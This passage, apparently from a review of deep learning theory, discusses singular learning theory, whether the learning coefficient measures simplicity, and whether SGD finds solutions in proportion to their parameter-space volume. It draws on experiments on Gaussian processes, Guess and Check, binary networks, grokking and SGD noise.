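σ_w also determines where training starts, so the chaotic networks might do worse because of how training searches rather than how much volume each function has. To test this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions without using any trained network. They multiplied the sampled probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level could fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends for both kinds of network. This supports the volume explanation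 for a small system, but larger networks need separate tests of whether volume predicts which functions training finds.

### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

The sampling experiments measured a function's total share of parameter space, whereas the learning coefficient λ describes the region around one solution. In the discussion under Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the mathematician Daniel Murfet cautioned against treating λ as a description length. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a program, while λ measures how much more it takes to make a nearly correct parameter setting more accurate. Murfet expects the two to be related but not the same.

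A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a table of rules, and a universal Turing machine can simulate any other by reading its code from a tape. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) let the universal machine misread symbols of the code. The probabilities of misreading are continuous parameters, so each program is a point in a continuous space and has a learning coefficient.

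Suppose the machine misreads one symbol with a small probability ε. If a single misreading can change the output, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to ε. The loss is then proportional to ε², and the symbol adds at most 1/2 to λ. If the program can correct any single misreading, a wrong output requires at least two misreadings. Its probability is then at most proportional to ε² and the loss at most proportional to ε⁴, so the symbol adds at most 1/4 to λ.

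A longer program can therefore have a lower λ. For example, a program with 100 binary symbols that all affect the output independently has λ = 50. A second version repeats the calculation three times and takes a majority vote, which it organises with 20 extra symbols. Its λ is at most 100/4 + 20/2 = 35. Both versions compute the same function, but with enough data the longer one has more posterior weight.

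Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior can distinguish between algorithms that make identical predictions. λ contains information that P(f) does not, because P(f) sums the volumes of all the algorithms that compute f. The result concerns Bayesian inference over programs and does not show that neural networks learn to correct errors.

### Description length relative to a model

Later work connected λ to a different kind of description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who transmits first a model and then a dataset encoded using that model. Describing the model less precisely takes less space, but the data then takes more. With n data points, the best tolerance for the model is about 1/n.

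The code gives short names to models that occupy a large volume of parameter space. If V(1/n) is the share of parameter space within the tolerance, the name has length −log V(1/n). By the volume law, the total message is longer than one coded with the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. This is the same complexity penalty as in the free energy. When m = 1, each doubling of the dataset adds about λ bits, because the sender must describe the model more precisely.

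This proves that λ is a description length, but only relative to the network's map from parameters to functions. The code assigns short descriptions to functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space, even if no short program computes them. In the one-parameter model of Lau and colleagues, a random lookup table has a lower λ than a simple function, so it would get the shorter description.

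Urdshals and colleagues also compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, before the loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with higher estimates were generally less compressible. When they compressed the models by storing each parameter with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. Some agreement is unsurprising, because both measurements depend on how much the loss rises when the parameters change. The comparison is still a useful check, because nobody knows the true λ of a large language model.

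In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues use a fixed description length instead of one that grows with log n. If a more accurate rule takes 900 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 9,000 examples. They tested such predictions on images of digits with colours and watermarks related to the correct answer. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

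### Skalse's criticism

Skalse argues that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well from limited data. A Bayesian learner's prior over parameters and its parameter-function map determine what it prefers, and Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either. The theorems apply equally to models that generalise well and models that generalise badly, so they cannot explain the difference. An explanation also has to show that the map gives more volume to the right functions.

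Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to x⁴. Each of the five coefficients has its own separate parameters. In the corrected version, the constant term is the product of five parameters, the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, and the other coefficients are products of intermediate numbers of parameters. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both pass through the point (1, 1). According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lower λ because more of its parameters can change without affecting the function, so the model is biased toward the more complex solution.

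If the inputs are varied enough to determine all five coefficients, λ as usually defined is 5/2 for both functions, so the ranking does not quite hold. The loss near either function behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, however many parameters it is a product of. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the volume near x⁴ is larger by a factor that grows only as the fourth power of log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance.

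Skalse's general point does not depend on this example, because the lookup-table model already shows that a more complex function can have a strictly lower λ.

### Replies to the criticism

Murfet replied that he thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, because the penalty for complexity depends on λ and not on the number of parameters. He distinguished this from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, and agreed that the theory is far from answering it. Skalse responded that this gap was exactly the criticism.

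Murfet and Skalse still disagreed about how much progress the theory represents. Murfet thought the link between λ and prediction error reduces the second question to why networks have low λ (and low values of a related quantity) on natural data. Skalse thought it more promising to study the parameter-function map directly.

Other replies argued that the polynomial model is unlike a neural network. The products that form the polynomial's coefficients have the same symmetries everywhere in parameter space, whereas a network's parameters can vary in more ways without changing its function when that function is simpler. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a line with several bends. If two neighbouring segments line up, the bend between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can vary without changing the function. Unused neurons also add this kind of freedom.

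Skalse accepted that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but replied that this is a fact about the networks' parameter-function map, not a consequence of Watanabe's theorems. The examples support both sides, because they give a concrete reason to expect the correlation, but that reason comes from how networks represent functions.

One commenter raised a similar objection to Skalse's own explanation, which relies on simplicity bias. The upper limit on P(f) applies to any parameter-function map with a short description, including that of a polynomial model that generalises badly. It prevents complex functions from having large volumes, but simple functions can still have small ones. On this view, networks do well because fewer useful simple functions have small volumes in them than in other models, which the upper limit does not explain. The sampling experiments show that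 many simple functions have large volumes in the networks tested, but they do not give a general theory of which ones do.

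## Does gradient training find solutions in proportion to their volume?

If gradient training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, training a network many times from random starting points should produce each function about as often as it appears among random parameter settings that fit the data. Researchers have compared these frequencies on small problems and found them close in some experiments but not in others. The debate is harder to follow because "volume" can mean three different things.

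### Three meanings of volume

The function volume is the share of all parameter settings that compute a given function, and it corresponds to phenotype frequency. Among only the settings that fit the training data, this share is the function's posterior probability. The low-loss volume is the size of the region around one trained network in which the loss stays below a chosen limit. One function can have many such regions, and one region can contain several functions that agree on the training data. The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at a given function, so its size is the chance that training finds that function.

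These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a model has one parameter between 0 and 10. Function A fits the data on an interval of width 1, and function B on an interval of width 0.1. Gradient descent ends at A from any starting point below 3 and at B from any starting point above 3. If parameters are drawn uniformly at random, guessing until one fits gives A 91% of the time, but gradient descent from a single draw gives A only 30%.

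The volume hypothesis is that networks generalise because solutions that generalise well make up most of the volume of solutions that fit the training data. The relevant measure is function volume, summed over all the functions that do well on new data. If the hypothesis is true, training does not have to favour solutions that generalise well, because almost any method of fitting the training data would find one.

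### How often training finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared function volumes with basins of attraction. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped training at the first epoch with no training errors and recorded how the network classified 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if all 100 classifications matched, so there were 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions. They trained a million networks in this setting and between 10,000 and a million in others.

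The researchers used a Gaussian process to estimate the posterior, because randomly guessed weights would practically never classify all 10,000 training images correctly. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, whose correlations depend on the architecture and the images. Standard formulas then give the distribution of outputs on the test images, given the correct outputs on the training images. The researchers drew a million samples from this distribution and converted each into 100 answers, one for each test image.

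The two sets of probabilities were very similar. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total in both cases. Their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10^-30. Average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other architectures, with several variants of SGD, and on data that included film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere.

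The match is less surprising than the number of possible functions suggests. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability was close to the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Agreement across hundreds of functions therefore mostly shows that the two methods have similar error rates on each image. The Gaussian process also describes an infinitely wide network rather than the one that was trained. For cross-entropy loss, which is more common in classification, the estimate needed a further approximation and the match was looser.

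The agreement also broke down when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of what training produced. Average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Noisy labels weaken the bias towards a few functions, so other influences on training matter more. Even with correct labels, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67% in one set of experiments, although function volumes do not depend on batch size.

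Mingard and colleagues attribute the correlation to the enormous range of function volumes. A function with many orders of magnitude more volume than another will probably also have a larger basin of attraction, even if volume and basin size are not exactly related. This argument implies a rough correlation, so training could still favour some functions more than their volume would suggest. They consider the arrival of the frequent a better analogy than a steady state, because they stopped training as soon as a network fit the data.

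### Guessing weights until the data fit

Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss landscapes are all you need*. They avoided the Gaussian process by drawing random weights until a network fit the training data, a method they called Guess and Check. On very small tasks, these networks generalised about as well as trained ones with the same normalised loss, which adjusts for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, and that any bias from SGD is secondary.

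Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used. They fitted 2,000 small image-recognition networks to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were drawn randomly from between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD almost stops. With a standard scheme that scales the starting weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change which class the network predicts.

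Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guessing had already found. These networks made no training errors, but SGD could still lower their loss, and it improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them. So in this setting, the functions that generalise best occupy a small part of the volume that fits the training data, but SGD still finds them. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guessing. Making them deeper consistently hurt guessing, while SGD got worse or stayed the same. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture.

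Their experiments used at most 32 training images, because guessing soon takes too much computation as images are added. Random guesses for 32 images with two possible labels each are all correct only about once in 4.3 billion tries. Mingard and colleagues used far more data and found that training matched the posterior more closely as the number of examples rose from 1,000 to 20,000. Dataset size might therefore explain part of the disagreement.

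### Measuring volume with larger training sets

Methods from statistical physics can estimate these volumes without relying on random guesses to find solutions. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with given training and test results. On a small task with spiral-shaped data, most of the volume at very low training loss belonged to networks with very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with network depth.

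Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They looked at which test results take up the most volume at low training loss, and compared these with the results of SGD. The journal version (2026) reports that high-entropy networks, the typical ones among those that fit the training data, generally did better than the networks SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrower networks.

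In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile these results with those of Peleg and Hein. They used networks whose weights are each +1 or −1, so volume is the number of weight settings. They estimated the density of states, g, which is the number of settings with each combination of training and test accuracy.

Their method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the weight settings. At each step it flips a few weights and calculates the new accuracies. Using the current estimate of g, it accepts the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. It then multiplies the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which makes the walk less likely to return there. If one pair of accuracies has a million times as many settings as another, the walk eventually accepts only about one in a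 million proposed moves from the rarer pair to the more common one, so it visits both about equally often. Once visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and repeats, until f is so close to 1 that the estimates barely change. The longest of these calculations took 645 hours.

Pakman and colleagues considered the weight settings that give no training errors, and took the most common test accuracy among them as the result of random sampling. The table shows results for their base model, which has about 76,000 weights, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

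| Training examples | MNIST, random sampling | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random sampling | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, and on Fashion-MNIST from 27.1 to 9.1. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the biases of gradient descent matter most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows.

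Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, the gap between random sampling and SGD with small batches grew slightly in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, though the differences are within the variation between runs. When the gap is measured as a ratio of test errors, it widened on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

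Pakman and colleagues point out that Yang and colleagues used much more training data than Peleg and Hein, but dataset size may not explain the whole dispute. In the binary networks, the gap narrowed but gradient descent still did better in all 18 settings, whereas high-entropy networks generally did better than SGD in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The results may also differ because the two studies define a fit differently. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues counted every network with no training errors. Gradient descent can keep lowering the loss after it has eliminated all training errors, so its networks may meet a stricter condition than the random ones.

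### What the remaining gap means

The density falls steeply on either side of its peak, and more steeply with more data. A randomly chosen network that fits 600 MNIST images will therefore almost never reach the 88.5% accuracy that gradient descent achieves. Trained networks come from a very small part of the volume that fits the images, so in this experiment training does not find functions in proportion to their volume.

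Volume still explains much of the performance. With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time, and a network can fit the training images without doing better than that on new ones. Random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 training examples and 83% with 600. The architecture alone makes most networks that fit the training images fairly good, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones.

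Binary weights make it hard to apply these numbers to ordinary networks. A weight of +1 or −1 cannot shrink to zero, so a network cannot switch off a neuron by removing its outgoing connections. In ordinary networks, unused neurons are one reason that simple functions have large volumes, so binary networks may have a weaker bias towards them. Binary weights also cannot change by small amounts, so there is no low-loss region whose volume shrinks smoothly and no learning coefficient to compare. Gradient descent cannot move directly between +1 and −1, so Pakman and colleagues trained with BinaryConnect, which adjusts hidden continuous weights and uses only their signs to calculate the output. It therefore searches a different space from the one whose settings they counted.

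### What theory says about width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random sampling can be worse than gradient descent. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network multiplies several weight matrices to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. Reconstruction is possible because the unknown matrix has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of only a few patterns. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent reconstructs such matrices well.

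The first theorem covers networks with no nonlinearity or with an antisymmetric one such as tanh. As the layers get wider, Guess and Check eventually does no better on unmeasured parts of the matrix than a single random draw that ignores the data. With no nonlinearity, this happens because each entry in a product of wide random matrices is a sum of many small terms. The entries become nearly independent, so measuring some of them gives almost no information about the rest.

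Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with a suitably scaled prior, Guess and Check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. A product of many random matrices tends to be close to rank one, so a deep network with random weights already tends to produce a simple matrix. Their experiments agreed with both theorems, while gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth they tried.

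The image networks in the other studies use ReLU, which is not antisymmetric, so the first theorem does not apply to them. Increasing the width of these networks made little difference to the results of random sampling in Peleg and Hein's experiments and usually improved them slightly in those of Pakman and colleagues.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a more favourable result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They choose a network at random from all those that fit the data, with every weight drawn evenly from a fixed range. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d could also explain the data. If the large network has width W and depth D, and n is the number of training examples, its error rate on new data is at most about

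w d W D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof builds many copies of the small network inside the large one. In each layer, only the weights that lead into the small network's neurons need particular values, which is about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total. Most of the other weights are free, like the unconstrained sites of a sequence. Errors can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network needs more precise weights, which adds the factor d. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 150,000, while the large network has about nine million parameters.

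The bound still grows with W, so it is not useful for extremely wide networks and does not conflict with the theorem about width in matrix factorisation. It is also only an upper limit on the error of random sampling, so gradient descent could do much better.

### Volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can measure only the region around a particular solution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) define this region as the nearby parameter settings that behave almost identically to the trained network, with an average Kullback-Leibler divergence below 0.01 between their outputs and the network's. For a Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate that random starting weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of falling in this region. This probability measures one piece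 of a function's volume. The chance that training finds the model is a different quantity, which depends on the basin of attraction.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by moving away from the trained network in random directions and recording how far they can go before its behaviour changes by more than a set tolerance. The volume depends on these distances raised to the power of the number of parameters, so it is determined by a few unusually long directions, which random sampling almost always misses. The basic method therefore gives volumes that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. Sampling flatter directions more often improves the estimates, but they do not know how close the corrected values are to the true volume. As the tolerance decreased, their volumes for Pythia also shrank as they would for a regular model, with an exponent of half the number of parameters. They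 suspect this comes from measuring behaviour instead of training loss, or from a Gaussian prior that limits the flat directions, so the result is not evidence against degeneracy.

Scherlis and Belrose then compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on the training data but badly on another set of images. By the end of training the poisoned network had a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, although for much of training it had a larger one. They doubt the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. In a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent narrows the spread of parameters much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so the distribution of parameters within the bowl does not match the posterior. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending anywhere in a given region is proportional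 to that region's volume.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured low-loss volumes for networks trained on different amounts of data. When the loss was computed on only 60 MNIST images, networks trained on those 60 had larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000, which generalised far better (97.7% test accuracy against 67.5%). The networks trained on all 60,000 also fit the 60 images, but training on the 60 alone never produced networks that generalised as well. Adding data shrank the low-loss volumes of networks that had not trained on it, until the networks trained on the larger dataset had the largest volumes.

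This supports the idea that training favours large regions, but it also shows that a larger region does not guarantee better generalisation. The measurements use the basic method that Scherlis and Belrose found to underestimate volumes badly. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences on MNIST are too large for this error to matter, because the networks trained on little data could consistently be perturbed further before reaching the loss limit.

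The pattern was the same at every dataset size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on two simpler tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97. On those tasks, training with enough data sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than solutions from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of the same kind could still have a large combined volume. This is possible, but measurements around single networks cannot test it. The differences in volume were also no larger than those between repeated runs.

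The arithmetic task also produces grokking, in which a network performs well on new data only long after it has fitted the training data. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, test accuracy rose sharply while the low-loss volume steadily shrank. By contrast, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a large entropy advantage for solutions that generalise in grokking tasks. The two findings are compatible because Fan and colleagues measured the region around one network, whereas entropy covers all parameter settings with a given test accuracy. Solutions that generalise could each occupy a small region but have more volume in total. The entropy study compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and the network gets stuck in solutions that do not generalise. If so, training on these tasks first reaches solutions with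 less total volume, the opposite of the arrival of the frequent.

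## Do networks in training move towards more degenerate solutions?

In small experiments, networks usually become less degenerate while the training loss is falling, so λ rises. In some grokking experiments, λ falls again later, when the loss is low. Both patterns fit the free energy formula, but that formula describes Bayesian learning, and a search that moves in small steps may never reach the region with the most posterior weight.

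### Rising λ in a toy model

The toy model of superposition, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, is small enough to analyse almost completely. It compresses several numbers into fewer and is trained to reconstruct the originals. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version that compresses six numbers into two, where only one of the six is non-zero at a time. The network assigns each number an arrow in a plane, and in its good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A hexagon uses all six arrows, while a pentagon leaves one out.

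| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the unused arrow | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

In the plain pentagon, the unused arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes all three, and each adds 1/2 to λ. By the free energy formula, with 100 data points, the hexagon's better fit lowers its free energy by about 2 relative to the pentagon's, while its higher λ raises it by about 7. With 10,000 data points, the better fit lowers it by about 206 and the higher λ raises it by about 14. Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 data points, and their samples showed the switch between 600 and 700.

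They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values the theory gives for particular polygons, and the estimated λ jumped upwards at each drop. The estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, which is impossible for λ itself, so only the order of the estimates is informative.

The rise in λ is consistent with the preference for low λ, because that preference applies between solutions with equal loss. Each step in training lowered the loss and raised λ, and the posterior also moves to solutions with lower loss and higher λ as the dataset grows. But the dataset in these runs stayed the same size, so Watanabe's theorem does not predict the steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the link between the theory and stepwise learning under SGD a conjecture.

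Chen and colleagues proposed that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some dataset size. Their analysis supported this for most of the moves they observed and was inconclusive for two. The converse does not hold, because the posterior switches from a pentagon to a hexagon and they never saw SGD do so. Some runs went from the plain pentagon to the one with a positive bias, which has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss. With enough data, that solution would have almost no posterior weight compared with the hexagon.

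### Falling λ during grokking

A fairer test of the preference for low λ compares solutions with similar training loss. Grokking allows this comparison because the network fits its training data long before it generalises. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats grokking as a move between two low-loss basins, from one where the network memorises to a more degenerate one where it generalises. The networks studied add two numbers modulo a prime p, using one hidden layer of K neurons that square their inputs.

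With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the estimated λ, averaged over 100 random starting points, rose to a peak and then declined. During the decline, accuracy on new data increased sharply while training accuracy barely changed. This fits a move to a more degenerate basin. However, the training also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay could lower λ by removing connections the network does not need, even if SGD does not tend towards degenerate regions.

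After the networks had generalised, λ kept falling but the total curvature of the loss began to rise. Fewer directions affected the loss, and those that did became steeper. This may help explain why Fan and colleagues found that the low-loss volume shrank during grokking, since steeper directions reduce the volume at a fixed tolerance even if λ is falling.

The study also derives formulas for λ. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying the input weights by a constant and dividing the output weights by its square does not change the function, which leaves 3p − 1 directions that matter. For a typical generalising solution, therefore,

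λ = ½K(3p − 1).

For the early memorising solution, the formula is λ = ½p·min(l, K), where l is the number of independent patterns the random hidden neurons can produce. For the values of K used in the experiments, this λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. Estimates of λ at the end of training grew linearly with both p and K, as the first formula predicts.

These formulas do not show that the generalising basin is more degenerate. A more degenerate solution has a lower λ, but for p = 53 and K = 1,024 the formulas give 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as fixed and counts only the output weights. A generalising network might also have a lower λ because it uses only some of its neurons, but it would have to use effectively no more than 343 of the 1,024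 to get below 27,136. The evidence that λ falls during grokking comes from the measurements, which are estimates that depend on the sampler's settings.

### Does free energy predict how long a transition takes?

Under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, a reaction's rate falls exponentially with the height of its energy barrier. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether neural networks follow a similar law, in which the number of training steps between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy.

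Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. As expected, the logarithm of the waiting time tended to fall as the change in free energy increased, but this trend explained little of the variation. The direction of the trend is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive when free energy falls, but then treats it as negative.

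A second test used 60 toy models of superposition. This time the trend was upwards, but it was downwards again with a cruder method of detecting the transitions, so Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. In another test, on a sine-wave task, a wide network that memorised had a lower estimated λ than a linear model that generalised. This is the opposite of the pattern expected in grokking, although the two models had different architectures.

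A weak relationship is not surprising, because the free energies of two basins do not determine how hard it is to get from one to the other. In the Arrhenius law, a reaction's rate depends on the barrier between two states, so a reaction that releases a lot of energy can still be slow if its barrier is high. Lakkapragada suggests measuring the barriers between basins directly, but there is no established method for doing this.

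### What a local search can reach

The posterior weight of a region depends on every parameter setting in it, wherever the region lies. SGD uses only the slope of the loss at its current position, and evolution uses only mutants of the genotypes that already exist. A solution can therefore have a large posterior weight and still be practically impossible to find.

An informal argument from an online discussion estimates how much this matters. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and lowers the loss only when all of them are in place. Training then has no slope to follow and has to find the solution by chance, which takes on the order of e^(1000c) steps, where c depends on the algorithm. If the parts instead form 20 chunks of 50, each of which lowers the loss by itself, training can find the chunks separately, which takes on the order of e^(50c) steps for each chunk. If c were 0.1, the first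 search would take about 10^43 steps and the second about 3,000 in total.

According to this argument, learning time depends mainly on the largest chunk that training has to find all at once. The chunks do not have to be independent. If a network learned two chunks of 50 parts and then a chunk of 30 that joins them, the two larger chunks would still take most of the time. The author says the argument has been neither worked out mathematically nor tested.

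Subset parity is an example of a task without useful chunks. The network receives a string of binary digits and has to decide whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. A guess at the subset that omits just one position gives the right answer for only half of random strings. With 50 digits and a hidden subset of 10, there are about 10 billion possible subsets. The number of steps SGD needs grows exponentially with the size of the hidden subset.

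Levine describes a related result that Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved. They studied two-layer networks learning functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Training proceeds in stages, and the time before each stage depends on how many inputs the network has to combine at once. For example, if the inputs are +1 or −1, the parity of three inputs is their product, x₁x₂x₃, and the network has to learn to use all three at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but is much easier to learn, because the network can learn to use one input at a time.

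Some RNA folds with a large F_p are similarly out of reach because they have no mutational link to the population's current fold. According to the informal argument, the time a network takes to reach a basin depends mostly on the dimension of the low-loss connections leading into it, which correspond to φ_pq, and less on the basin's size, which corresponds to F_p. The obstacles differ, however, because no single mutation can produce the unlinked fold, whereas in subset parity the network can move in any direction but the slope gives almost no information about which way to go.

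### Neutral drift along low-loss paths

In training, the closest equivalent of neutral drift is movement along a path of low loss. In 2018, two research groups found that curved low-loss paths often connect solutions from separate training runs, a property called mode connectivity. Later work found that straight low-loss paths can connect two networks if they share the early part of their training.

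However, SGD rarely travels along these paths. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) explains this with a simple loss, ½g(y)x². The loss is zero along the line x = 0, which forms the floor of a valley, and g(y) is the curvature of the valley's sides at each point. Noise keeps moving x away from zero, and on average this pushes y towards places where g is smaller and the valley is wider. At equilibrium, the probability of being at y is proportional to 1/√g(y), so a place with 100 times the curvature is ten times less likely. Curvature reduces the low-loss volume by the same factor. (The paper gives the probability as proportional to 1/g(y), which omits a factor of 1/2 from the derivative of the loss.)

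Di Carlo and colleagues then constructed low-loss paths between image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The curvature rose sharply between the endpoints. They placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a version of SGD that could move only along it. The networks returned to the nearest endpoint, even where this slightly increased the loss. They returned faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which increase the noise in SGD. Without the restriction, SGD left the path in other directions, so the experiment shows which way the noise moves a network along the path, but not where ordinary training would take it.

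This is more like evolution with a high mutation supply, where the population concentrates on the most robust genotypes, than like neutral drift in a small population.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) extends the idea from curvature to λ. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero on the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. Away from the crossing, λ is 1/2 on b = 0 and 1/4 on a = 0. If the process starts on b = 0, the noise pushes a towards zero, because b can move further before the loss rises when a is smaller. When the process reaches the crossing, it continues along the more degenerate line, a = 0. In the limit of a very small learning rate, it never goes back.

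For a general loss, Larsson's analysis suggests that the process passes through regions of lower and lower λ and ends in the most degenerate region it can reach without leaving the set of zero-loss solutions. The starting point therefore limits where the process can end, just as a population's neutral network limits where it can drift. Larsson derives the likely behaviour within each region but does not prove that the dynamics converge to it. The analysis also requires an analytic loss and equal noise in every direction, but SGD's noise is not equal in every direction.

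### How SGD's noise differs from Bayesian sampling

With a suitable amount of noise, Langevin dynamics eventually visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that SGD does not become Langevin dynamics even when the steps are very small, because SGD's noise varies with direction and position. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) notes that treating SGD as posterior sampling also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that training reaches a steady state.

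According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), SGD's noise is strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest, which makes it harder for a network to stay in a sharp region. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that, in a model with two valleys, SGD favors the flatter valley even more than the equilibrium distribution does.

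SGD's noise can also disappear for some parameters. If all of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias are zero, the gradient for those parameters is zero on every example, so no batch can change them. Two identical neurons receive identical updates and stay identical. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that SGD's noise pulls networks towards such states. Unused and duplicate neurons tend to lower λ, so this pull is one way training could favour degenerate solutions without sampling from the posterior.

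Corlouer and colleagues derived SGD's long-run distribution for deep linear networks that learn to reproduce a target matrix. If the training targets contain no random errors, SGD's noise vanishes once the network fits them. The strength of each learned pattern then settles at a single value, as it would without any noise, whereas a posterior would still be spread over a range of values. If the targets contain random errors, the noise persists and the distribution is close to a Boltzmann distribution, which has the same exponential form as the posterior. The derivation assumes a special alignment of the weights, but the main predictions held in experiments that relaxed this assumption.

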